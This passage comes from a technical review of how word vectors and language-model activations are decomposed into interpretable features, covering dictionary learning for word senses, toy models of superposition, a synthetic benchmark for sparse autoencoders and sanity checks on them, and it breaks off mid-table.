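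Ambiguous words also suggest that d labels may be too few. The main test below uses only 200 ambiguous words, but they have 704 senses, more than twice the number of axes in a 300-dimensional space. They do not require 704 labels, because senses of different words can share one, as the river-related senses of "bank", "fork" and "spring" do. But a whole vocabulary could easily involve more than 300 themes.

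### One vector for several words

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, claim that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, drawn match) + …

Nobody has vectors for the separate senses, so they tested the claim on artificial ambiguous words. They picked two random words, counted every occurrence of either as an occurrence of one new word, and computed a vector for it while keeping all the other vectors fixed. Over a wide range of frequency ratios, the new vector lay close to the plane spanned by the two old ones. The cosine of the angle between the new vector and the plane averaged 0.97, compared with about 0.08 for a random vector in 300 dimensions. In the weighted sum of the old vectors that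 approximates the new one, the more frequent word had a weight of about 1. The rarer word's weight fell roughly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, much more slowly than the ratio grew.

Their explanation starts from a model of how text is produced. A unit vector c, which they call a discourse, represents what the text is about and drifts slowly through the space. At each point, the probability of a word w is proportional to exp(c · v(w)), so the most likely words are those whose vectors point towards c. Fitting vectors to this model makes the dot product of two words approximate their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often the two words occur together than chance would predict.

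Now merge word 1 with word 2, which is r times rarer. A word that occurs only near word 1 will occur near the merged word just as often as before, but the merged word is 1 + 1/r times as common as word 1. The PMI therefore falls by log(1 + 1/r). For words that occur only near word 2, it falls by log(1 + r). If few words occur near both, and the neighbours' vectors are otherwise spread evenly, the best vector for the merged word is approximately

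(1 − β₁ log(1 + 1/r)) v₁ + (1 − β₂ log(1 + r)) v₂,

where β₁ and β₂ are small constants. If both were 0.1, a word 100 times rarer than its partner would still have a weight of 0.54. An average weighted by frequency would give it 0.01. The logarithm thus lets an uncommon sense leave a visible trace in the vector. The derivation needs r to be below roughly the number of dimensions, so in 300 dimensions the formula may not hold for a sense that is many hundreds of times rarer than the main one.

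The merging experiment favours neither rotations nor dictionaries, because turning the axes does not change the angle between a vector and a plane. It also leaves the harder problem open. Given only the vector for "tie", we can write it as a sum in infinitely many ways.

### Two thousand atoms of discourse

Arora and colleagues get around this by analysing all the words together. The discourses that produce "tie" in its clothing sense also produce "blouse" and "trousers", so one atom for clothing can serve all three words. They fitted a dictionary of 2,000 atoms to 300-dimensional vectors for 68,430 words, trained on English Wikipedia. They allowed each word at most five active atoms, a limit they chose by experiment. Five is far below 150, the ceiling for unique codes in 300 dimensions, although the codes only approximate the vectors.

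The words nearest to an atom indicate its theme. One atom lies near "instagram, twitter, facebook" and another near "membrane, mitochondria, cytosol". The weights could have been negative but almost never were. Arora and colleagues suggest that the discourses in which a word appears explain its vector better than those in which it does not.

The size of the dictionary was judged by whether its atoms were repeatable. In five runs from different random starts, about two-thirds of the atoms in one dictionary had a near-duplicate in the others, with a dot product above 0.85. Two atoms that close tend to have the same ten nearest words. Random directions in 300 dimensions would almost never be that close, so these atoms reflect structure in the word vectors.

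The researchers then merged the duplicates and discarded unstable atoms, which left 2,376, slightly more than the 2,000 in a single run. This agreement is limited evidence for the number 2,000, because the total depends on the rule for discarding atoms. If a third of the atoms in each run had no near-duplicate in the other runs, the five runs contained over 3,300 unmatched atoms, most of which must have been discarded. The published rule keeps any atom whose dot product with some atom from another run is above 0.2. Most random directions would also pass that test, so the researchers probably applied a stricter rule.

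About 10 per cent of the remaining atoms had no usable meaning. Some corresponded to the user names of Wikipedia editors, or the surnames of people called Albert. Removing the unusable atoms and the 25 used by the most words left 2,095.

### The five atoms of "bank"

Arora and colleagues print both the atoms for "bank" and the senses of the word listed in their test. The matches between them in this table are a reader's judgement.

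| Listed sense of "bank" | Words nearest to the matching atom |
|---|---|
| Financial institution | hsbc, banks, citibank |
| Land beside a river | river, tributaries, watershed |
| To rely on someone | perhaps: believe, own, why |
| Row of similar objects | none |
| Tilting of an aircraft | none |

Of the two atoms left over, one is near "masjid, chowk, bazar", words common in South Asian place names, and the other is near "hermetic, occult, freemasonry". Arora and colleagues warn that the last atom or two in a word's code are often mistakes.

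"Tie" has one atom for clothing ("trousers, blouse, waistcoat"), one for wiring ("wires, cables, wiring"), and two for sport, one near "season, teams, winning" and the other near "scoreline, goalless, equaliser". Its fifth atom is near "operatic, soprano, mezzo" and looks like an error. So a word with five atoms need not have five senses, since one sense can take up two atoms while another has none. The limit of five atoms is also the same for every word, although the test words have between 2 and 14 listed senses.

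### The police lineup

Arora and colleagues devised a test, which they call a police lineup, to measure how often atoms match known senses. Students described each of the 704 senses with eight related words, taken mainly from definitions and example sentences in online dictionaries and WordNet, a database of English word senses. The tool sense of "axe", for example, became "handle, harvest, cutting, split, tool, wood, battle, chop". The program receives an ambiguous word and 20 such lists. On average, 3.5 of the lists describe the word's true senses, and the rest belong to other words. The program takes the five atoms of the word and of its inflected forms, such as plurals and past tenses, and finds the two best-matching lists for each atom. It then returns the lists with the highest scores.

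Precision is the share of returned senses that are correct, and recall is the share of true senses that the program returns. Arora and colleagues reported the scores with four answers in the 2018 journal version of their paper, and the scores with two answers in an earlier version.

| Who chooses from 20 senses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of four | 18% | 20% |
| Atoms, four answers | 65% | 75% |
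| Atoms, two answers | 76% | 50% |
| Non-native speakers of English | 74% | 54% |
| Native speakers | 85% | 79% |

Arora and colleagues conclude that their method does about as well as non-native speakers. The human figures come from only ten graduate students, five native speakers and five non-native, who each judged 20 words. The non-native speakers' precision ranged from 51 to 94 per cent, so the comparison is rough.

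Since WordNet has far more than 2,000 senses, Arora and colleagues consider the atoms too coarse to stand for senses by themselves, so they add to each score a measure of how well the list fits the word's original vector. Part of the success may therefore come from recognising that "river" and "hill" go with "bank", which doesn't require atoms. Still, the method outscored a baseline built on word2vec (the software that includes skip-gram) and a rival method by Mu, Bhat and Viswanath. With GloVe vectors, precision was 2.3 points lower and recall 5.8 points lower, so the result does not depend on one way of training vectors.

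The earlier version also tested programs that cluster the words found near an ambiguous word, and they did little better than chance. One produced the cluster "dog, dogs, breed" for "abstract". An intrusion test cannot catch this kind of error, because a judge would find the cluster coherent even though it matches no sense of "abstract".

Two standard tasks gave more modest results. In one, a program groups about 40 passages containing the same word by the word's sense. The atoms scored higher than the method of Mu and colleagues on one measure (an F-score of 58.6 against 57.1 with two groups) and lower on another (a V-measure of 6.1 against 7.3). The second task tests how well computed similarities between words in context match human ratings. The atoms reached a correlation of 0.652, compared with 0.622 for ordinary skip-gram vectors, so separating the senses helped only a little. Huang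 and colleagues had reached 0.657 by training separate vectors for each sense from the text, whereas the atoms came from word vectors that had already been trained.

### What a rotation could have shown

A rotation can also show that a word is ambiguous. If one axis lines up with rivers and another with finance, "bank" will have large coordinates on both, as "ferrari" did on two ICA axes. For a single word, an oblique rotation can reproduce the dictionary's decomposition, because five independent atoms can all serve as axes in 300 dimensions.

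The next word will use other atoms, and a fixed rotation cannot give each of 2,000 themes its own axis. The themes without their own axis would still be in the vectors as combinations of axes, but someone would have to know which combinations to look for.

The lineup does not test whether this matters. Its scoring would work equally well with the five axes on which a word has its largest coordinates. Because the wrong senses come from randomly chosen words, 300 broad themes might be enough to rule most of them out. Arora and colleagues did not try a rotation or a dictionary of exactly 300 atoms. When they tried 300-dimensional vectors from an older method called NNSE, precision fell by 25 points and recall by 28. But they fitted a large dictionary to those vectors too, so the drop is due to the vectors and not to a shortage of labels. The lineup is therefore good evidence that an overcomplete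 dictionary can recover senses, but it does not show that a rotation would fail.

### A thousand word factors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, fitted 1,000 atoms, which they call word factors, to 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe, fastText, skip-gram and a method related to skip-gram. They required the weights to be zero or positive. Like Faruqui and colleagues, they penalized total weight rather than allowing every word five atoms, because words differ in how many themes they involve. They tried penalties from 0.3 to 1 and chose 0.5.

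To name an atom, the researchers read the words that make up the top 20 per cent of its total weight, counting frequent words more heavily. This usually gives dozens of words, a much harder test than the five on an intrusion card. One atom's list has about 70 words, all superlatives, including "strongest", "funniest", "youngest" and "sharpest". They could not identify a meaning for somewhat under 10 per cent of the atoms. That leaves more than 900 named atoms, about three for each dimension, though the researchers did the naming themselves.

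Many of those names repeat. For example, Zhang and colleagues found several atoms for the past tense. They grouped atoms that tend to be active on the same words, but their clustering method takes the number of groups as an input, so that number is not an independent count of distinct concepts either.

The codes separate some senses cleanly. "China" combines an atom for countries, one for Chinese places and one for pottery, because the training text did not distinguish "China" from "china". "Apple" has atoms for technology, fruit, dessert and organisms. An English dictionary would list the company and the fruit, so the last three atoms describe aspects of a single sense.

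Zhang and colleagues also used the atoms to correct word analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". Ordinary vector arithmetic accepts the nearest word, but they also required the answer to score higher on the relevant group of atoms. For example, "queen" had to score higher on the female atoms than the male words in that category did. Accuracy rose from 72.7 to 78.0 per cent for GloVe and from 72.7 to 76.6 per cent for skip-gram. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because picking the right group requires knowing what each category of question is about. Still, it shows that the atoms' weights follow these relations across many words, including those not at the top of an atom's list.

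### Atoms that are words

Most atoms in Templeton's *Word Equations* are the vectors of common words, so they don't need a separate naming step. To choose them, he starts with the 30,000 most frequent words and keeps about 11,000 nouns, verbs and adjectives. A program then picks 3,000 of these one at a time, favouring words that are similar to many others but not to those already picked.

In early trials, each of these atoms mixed grammar with meaning, so Templeton added the 11 grammatical directions. He set them at right angles to each other and removed their components from the word atoms. A word's weight on each grammatical direction is its dot product with that direction, as on a rotated axis. The method therefore combines a partial rotation, covering 11 directions, with an overcomplete code for the rest. The code for "carbon" has 20 non-zero weights, of which 11 are grammatical and nine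 belong to words.

The code for "wizards", one of 25 words that Templeton picked at random, begins with 0.65 × magic and 0.41 × witches. It also includes small weights for "dragons" and "knights", and for "tech" and "guru", which presumably come from uses such as "computer wizards".

Templeton ran an intrusion test on randomly chosen atoms. Each question showed four top words from an atom and one intruder, and three online workers answered it.

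| Vectors | Intruders found |
|---|---|
| fastText, original | 31% |
| Faruqui's sparse code, 3,000 atoms | 77% |
| Word atoms | 80% |
| Word atoms, with the atom's name as a hint | 84% |

The gap between the two sparse codes is within the margin of error unless the judges see the names. By the same rough count as for SPINE, 80 per cent corresponds to about 2,260 coherent atoms out of 3,011. Judging by the original axes, the same number of random directions would give about 410. The 80 per cent is much higher than the 28 and 42 per cent that Subramanian and colleagues found for Faruqui's codes on other vectors. Part of the difference may come from easier questions, since Templeton's intruders only had to rank in the bottom half on the tested atom, not also high on another.

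Naming atoms after words does not remove ambiguity, because an atom copied from a word's vector carries all of that word's senses. The code for "carbon" includes a little "sink", presumably from carbon sinks, but the "sink" atom also includes any meaning its vector picked up from text about kitchens. If "bank" were an atom, its name would not show which kind of bank a word's weight on it referred to. Arora's unnamed atoms are better suited to separating senses because they are fitted to many words at once, which can isolate a theme those words share from their other senses. Templeton also warns that two similar vectors can receive very different codes, so readers should not read too much into any single equation.

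### How many meanings are there?

Dictionaries of 1,000, about 2,000 and 3,011 atoms all gave mostly readable labels for 300-dimensional vectors. The researchers chose the size in each case. Zhang and colleagues found qualitatively similar results with other settings, which is reassuring about the method but means that 1,000 is not a measurement of the number of concepts.

The right number also depends on how finely one divides meaning. Arora and colleagues ran sparse coding again on the atoms themselves, representing each one with at most two of 200 new atoms. The atom for biochemistry was roughly a sum of the new atoms for biology and chemistry, so biochemistry counts as its own concept in the first dictionary but as a combination of two in the second. What counts as a sense is flexible too. Arora and colleagues treat two uses of a word as different senses if different words surround them,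 so "paint" has different senses in "paint the wall" and "paint a mural".

A word's atoms also depend on the training text, so they can lack a meaning that English speakers know. In GloVe vectors trained on a crawl of the web, Zhang and colleagues found that "king" has an atom for bedding, because shops sell king-size beds. In GloVe vectors trained only on Wikipedia, "king" lacks that atom. They found that in Wikipedia, "king" occurs near typical words of the royal atom more than 30 times as often as near those of the bedding atom.

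The atoms therefore do match known senses, but only approximately, and the match does not show how many concepts the vectors contain. Atoms that recur across runs are better evidence than readable atoms, because a single run can produce readable atoms at almost any dictionary size. Testing whether a method recovers the right number of concepts requires a space whose full list of concepts is known beforehand, and no collection of real word vectors comes with such a list.

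## Small trained networks: do they store more features than dimensions?

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested the superposition hypothesis, an idea about much larger networks, by training small networks to store features in fewer dimensions than there were features. The researchers had invented the features, so they had a complete list and could check what happened to each one.

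According to this hypothesis, a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them along nearly perpendicular directions. Because these directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with one another. If the features are sparse, few are active at once, and the interference may do less harm than leaving features out. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the networks people train are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks".

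A neuron is one coordinate of a layer in which the network applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Some of this mixing is inevitable if a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

### The toy model

The model uses the set-up of the rank proof, x = Az, and adds a ReLU.

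1. The input z lists the values of M invented features. Each feature is active with probability p and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is zero.
2. A narrow linear layer turns the M values into d numbers, x = Az. The columns a₁ to a_M of A are the feature directions.
3. The network reads each feature along the direction that stores it. It takes the dot product aᵢ · x, adds a constant cᵢ (the bias), and replaces negative results with zero.
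4. Training adjusts A and the constants to reduce the squared error between the output and z. The error on feature i counts in proportion to its importance Iᵢ, which the experimenter sets.

This procedure does not require the network to overlap its directions. The network can instead drop a feature by shrinking its direction to zero and using the constant to output the feature's average value.

Elhage and colleagues first trained the model without the ReLU. However sparse the features were, it stored the d most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. The error of such a linear network behaves like

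Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. Storing a feature at full length removes its part of the first sum, but any overlap with other directions adds to the second. For a linear network, an extra feature beyond d never pays for the interference it causes.

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the part of that interference that comes from negative dot products, as it did with the three directions at 120 degrees. Adding a slightly negative constant before the ReLU removes small positive dot products too. As features become sparser, a larger share of the inputs with any active feature have only one.

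With five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were active. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, as the linear network did. When each was active on 20 per cent of inputs, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 10 per cent it stored all five in a regular pentagon. Each direction in the pentagon has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a dot product of 0.31, and two other directions at 144 degrees, with a dot product of −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the constant removes most of the 0.31. The constant also weakens the true signal, but the network learns slightly longer directions, which offsets this.

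Larger versions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20, changed in the same way as the features became sparser. The less important features started sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones last.

### Keeping, sharing or dropping a feature

To find out when each outcome occurs, Elhage and colleagues trained many networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and p from 1 down to 0.01. The best arrangement changed abruptly between storing only the first feature, storing both in opposite directions, and storing only the second.

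The earlier calculation for two yes-or-no features on one line also works for these features, whose values range from 0 to 1. If the two features are equally important and the constants are zero, sharing the line gives an expected total error of p²/3, while dropping one feature and guessing its average gives p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent, compared with a third for yes-or-no features. If one feature is only a tenth as important as the other, the threshold falls to 16 per cent.

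Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) solved a related model exactly in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, with fewer neurons than features. At the optimum, a little more space would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a dimension to itself if more space would still reduce the loss by more than this once it has the whole dimension, and it gets no space if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less.

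Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average square. It is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. If the kurtosis is 3 (the value for a bell curve) or less, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. For features that are active with probability p and spread evenly around zero when active, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), so sharing requires p below 0.6. At p = 0.05 the kurtosis is 36, and among the features that share dimensions, the most important can be up to 17.5 times as important as the least.

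### What share of a dimension does a feature get?

Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the features j, including i itself. (Scherlis and colleagues call the same quantity capacity.) It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, and it counts as 0 for a dropped feature. In an opposite pair, each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = ½.

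In the trained networks, the values clustered at a few fractions, each belonging to a regular arrangement.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In every row, the features' shares add up to the number of dimensions. To see why they can never add up to more, let G = AᵀA be the M-by-M table of dot products between feature directions, and let gᵢ be its i-th column. The numerator of Dᵢ is the square of the i-th entry of gᵢ, and the denominator is the squared length of gᵢ. So Dᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between gᵢ and the i-th axis of the M-dimensional space of feature lists.

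G has rank at most d, which means that all its columns lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. Within that subspace, the vector closest in angle to the i-th axis is the axis's own shadow, its perpendicular projection. The squared cosine of that angle equals the squared length of the shadow, so Dᵢ cannot exceed it. The squared lengths of all M shadows add up to the dimension of the subspace, which gives

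D₁ + D₂ + … + D_M ≤ d.

Superposition thus divides the same d dimensions among more features. Scherlis and colleagues also point out that, for independent features of equal variance, Dᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature and its dot-product readout, before the network adds the constant and applies the ReLU. These squared correlations average at most d/M, which agrees with the earlier limit on linear readouts. The toy networks avoid that limit only because the features are sparse and the ReLU filters the readouts.

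A feature's dimensionality can be below 1 even when no information is lost. In the toy plane, the country and diplomacy directions have a dot product of 0.45, so each has a dimensionality of 0.83, but oblique readouts still recover both exactly. Their dimensionalities total 1.67, so this arrangement leaves part of the plane's two dimensions unused.

In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1 and then near ½ over wide ranges of sparsity. At ½, the network stores about 60 features as opposite pairs and drops the other 340. Sixty is far fewer than the exponential numbers that the coin-toss proof allows. Even the square antiprism has fewer than three features per dimension.

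### Telling a rotated code from a superposed one

Mixed responses in single neurons are poor evidence of superposition, as the 45-degree turn in the country and office example showed. The toy model's hidden layer has no special axes. As with a space of word vectors, rotating it changes none of the dot products in AᵀA, and so none of the outputs.

The table AᵀA distinguishes a superposed code from a rotated orthogonal one, because only the superposed code has nonzero entries off the diagonal. This holds even when the orthogonal code's neurons each respond to several features.

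Overlap alone is not enough either, because nobody may be able to recover what is stored along the overlapping directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore define superposition by two conditions on a set of features:

- each feature's direction has a non-zero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set;
- a single decoder recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for some chosen tolerance ε.

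This test is stricter than the one Elhage and colleagues propose, which is whether AᵀA has no inverse. When there are more features than dimensions, AᵀA never has an inverse, even if the network has dropped every surplus feature.

Features can also come to share a neuron by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Training starts from random weights, so two unrelated features may start out on the same neuron. Regularisation (an extra penalty in the training objective) or noise in the neurons can then strengthen the overlap. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, for example, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and in about eight of those pairs, both features should start out most strongly tied to the same neuron.

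If two such features lie at opposite ends of a neuron and rarely occur together, their directions overlap and a ReLU can recover both. They therefore meet both of Prieto's conditions, even if the network has thousands of unused neurons. To show that a network stores more features than dimensions, one must also count the recoverable features. Shi and colleagues do this with the packing degree, the number of features per dimension that meet both conditions for a stated type of decoder and tolerance. Only a packing degree above 1 supports the superposition hypothesis.

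Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with ten features and five hidden neurons, adding a ReLU to the hidden layer so that it had real neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron stored one feature. When they were active on 5 to 8 per cent of inputs, the five neurons stored eight features, and each neuron responded to more than one. At intermediate frequencies, some neurons stored a single feature while others stored several, so finding a few single-feature neurons in a layer does not rule out superposition in the rest.

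### When interference helps

Independent features are convenient for experiments, but features in language are correlated. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. Elhage and colleagues tested some simple correlations. Features that always occurred together took directions at right angles if there was room, and pointed in similar directions if there was not. With still less room, the network represented only the sum of each pair, along a single direction. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions, where they did not interfere with each other.

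Prieto and colleagues took their correlations from real text. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. Each word was a feature, with the value 1 if it appeared in a given block of 20 lines or paragraphs and 0 if it did not. They used about 1.6 million of these blocks to train the same kind of network that Elhage and colleagues had used.

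In that network, interference often improved the readout. Words connected with the Beatles are too rare to get much space of their own. When "Beatles" or a band member's surname was the only active word, the network barely reproduced it. In real passages, it reproduced the same words with an R² above 0.5, because related words raised their readouts. In 81 per cent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the network reproduced the word better than when it appeared alone. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative constant and the ReLU usually suppressed the false alarm.

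Some words did not need the ReLU. A linear decoder recovered the twelve months with an R² of 0.98, although no month was at right angles to all the others. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. It is consistent with the rank proof, because the proof assumed that features vary freely, and word counts are strongly correlated. A few principal axes therefore capture much of their variation, and overlaps between words that occur together carry useful information. The months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months often appear in the same passages.

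The number of dimensions, d, and weight decay both affect which solution a network learns. Filtering with a ReLU needs a direction of about length 1 for each of the M stored features, so the squared lengths add up to roughly M. The solution that relies on correlations projects onto the leading principal axes, and its squared lengths add up to only d. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours this second solution. Prieto and colleagues found that related words clustered together at d = 200. The clusters weakened at d = 800 and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

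They also counted the words in a network with 800 dimensions, using a score of 0.5 as the cut-off. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, for a total of 5.7 words per dimension. The cut-off is lenient, since the best linear decoder reached an R² of ½ for two features forced to share one line. Even so, the linear group is smaller than the number of dimensions, and the total exceeds 800 only when it includes the words that need a non-linear decoder.

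A second experiment shows how such a count can go wrong. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell in which direction one US city lies from another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. Projected onto two particular directions, the cities' vectors form a map of the country. Two features, the coordinates, are enough to describe this map, and each city is a pair of values. Counting each city as a feature would wrongly give 1,000 features in a plane. A linear readout predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 97.9 to 93.2 per cent when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22.4 per cent, about the level of guessing among four quadrants, when they removed only those directions.

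### Recovering known features from the vectors alone

In all these experiments, the researchers could read the feature directions from A, but anyone studying a real network has only the vectors x. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests whether sparse autoencoders can find the directions from such vectors when the true directions are known.

Here a program sets the feature directions, instead of a network learning them. It places 16,384 directions at random in 768 dimensions, more than 21 per dimension, and then nudges them apart. The absolute cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Each vector is a weighted sum of the active features, 34 on average, plus a fixed offset. Some features occur far more often than others, and some are correlated. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its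 parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal", and siblings are never active together.

The codes have 34 active features, far fewer than 384, the most for which uniqueness can be guaranteed in 768 dimensions. With the constants in the earlier formulas set to 1, sparse optimisation needs about 210 dimensions for 34 active features, while the construction that guarantees an accurate linear readout on every input needs about 11,200. Good recovery therefore looks possible for someone who knows the dictionary, but it is not guaranteed for the one-step encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

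Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 atoms, on 200 million vectors. They varied the average number of active atoms from 15 to 45 and scored the results in several ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient pairs each atom with a different true feature so that the cosines are as high as possible, then averages them. A perfect match scores 1, and random directions would score roughly 0.15.
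- Uniqueness is the number of different features that are the closest match to some atom, divided by the number of atoms.
- The F1 score treats each atom as a detector for its closest feature and penalises both misses and false alarms.
- Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the vectors.

No type of autoencoder recovered the features perfectly, and the types that reconstructed the vectors best were not the ones that found the right features. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the vectors on their own, had the best F1 scores and correlation coefficients but reconstructed the vectors poorly. Autoencoders based on matching pursuit, which pick atoms one at a time, reconstructed the vectors well by using the overlaps between features, but did not learn the true directions.

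That failure complicates the report by Klindt and colleagues that more powerful encoders recover codes better. With the right dictionary, a better encoder computes more accurate weights. If the dictionary must also be learned, a flexible encoder can compensate for wrong atoms, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the dictionary is right.

Sparse autoencoders have a known difficulty with hierarchical features, where one concept is a kind of another. Every vector that contains "golden retriever" also contains "dog", so one atom that points along the sum of the two directions can replace two active atoms. As with the fish and sea atoms, this lowers the sparsity penalty even though the atom matches neither feature exactly.

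The benchmark does not test whether an autoencoder can discover how many features there are. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms can name at most 4,096 of the 16,384 features. The correlation coefficient averages only over the atoms, so it can be perfect even when the other 12,288 features have no name. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the narrow width deliberately, because they expect autoencoders for language models to have fewer atoms than the model has features.

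### From toy networks to large ones

The toy networks show that ordinary training can produce superposition, which the theory alone could not show. But the experimenter chooses to have more features than dimensions and penalises the network for every feature it fails to reproduce. A language model is trained to predict text without a list of features, so researchers have to measure in the model itself how many features it stores and whether there are more of them than dimensions.

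The details of the geometry may not carry over either. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suspect that the neat polygons and polyhedra partly reflect their set-up. I think they are right to suspect this, since the other models produced different shapes. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, the features that share dimensions form one large overlapping group, and word counts from real text produced clusters and circles.

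SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature has one fixed direction and that vectors are sums of those directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a method that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work there, because real activations may not be built this way. But the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen with real models, including that Matryoshka autoencoders find good features but reconstruct poorly, so it is a more credible stand-in than networks with five features.

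Shi and colleagues describe findings from language models that do not fit the assumption of one direction per feature. Some quantities vary along curves, and some concepts occupy several dimensions. In these cases, counting the directions in a dictionary would not give the number of concepts, even if every direction were correct.

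## Language-model activations: overcomplete dictionaries against bases of d axes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a new vector, called an activation, for each token at every layer. Unlike word vectors, activations depend on the preceding text. They are also longer, with 2,304 numbers in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3 8B.

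Rotating Gemma's activations gives 2,304 axes to name. Most researchers instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with tens of thousands of atoms. Many of those atoms are readable, but it is much harder to tell whether the model contains that many concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder computes its code

SPINE, the sparse autoencoder for word vectors, already had the basic design. The encoder gives every atom i a reading direction eᵢ and a constant cᵢ, and computes the atom's weight for a vector x in one step:

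zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ).

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the atoms a₁ to a_M, plus a fixed offset b:

x̂ = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M + b.

Training adjusts the reading directions, atoms and constants to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, averaged over many activations. Faruqui and colleagues used nearly the same objective, but their program searched for each word's weights separately, while an autoencoder computes the weights of every input with the same formula.

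Newer versions control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps the s largest weights for each input and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more atoms than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom.

The researcher sets the size of the dictionary before training, usually as a multiple of d called the expansion factor. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give 16, 32 and 64 as typical values and use 32. For Gemma 2 2B, this makes M = 32 × 2,304 = 73,728 atoms. They allow between 80 and 320 active atoms on average, far below 1,152, the largest number for which sparse codes can be guaranteed unique in this space. Because the researchers chose M, its value alone is not evidence about the model.

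### The first dictionaries for transformers

Yun and colleagues (2021) extended sparse coding from word vectors to BERT, a transformer language model, and analysed all its layers together. According to Klindt and colleagues, word senses separated more clearly in later layers, and some atoms responded to repeated patterns in the text.

In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) made sparse autoencoders the standard tool. Both studied small transformers and found atoms for such things as DNA sequences and legal terms. Cunningham and colleagues found their atoms easier to interpret than ICA axes, random directions, or directions from principal component analysis (PCA).

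Neither study measured the number of concepts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) points out that both assume the model stores more features than it has dimensions. The ICA baseline was also weak. According to *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), Cunningham and colleagues used an unoptimised ICA routine from a general-purpose software library, and this routine performs poorly on language-model activations.

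### Readable atoms from random directions

If readable atoms count as concepts of the model, an autoencoder that has learned less about the model should have fewer of them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary autoencoders with deliberately limited ones. They trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, mainly using activations from the twelfth of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers.

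- In the frozen-decoder version, the atoms stay at their random starting directions.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the reading directions stay random, and only the thresholds and the atoms can be learned.
- In the soft-frozen version, each atom can move, but its cosine with its starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

They measured readability automatically, using two language models. The first read passages that strongly activated an atom and described what the passages had in common. The second used that description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate the atom. Half of those passages activated it, so guessing scores 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.90 on average, and its soft-frozen version scored 0.88.

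The next table gives explained variance for JumpReLU autoencoders with 160 active atoms, and editing scores for BatchTopK autoencoders. The editing test changes the atoms' weights for "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan, then checks whether its other answers about Paris stay the same.

| Version | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
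| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
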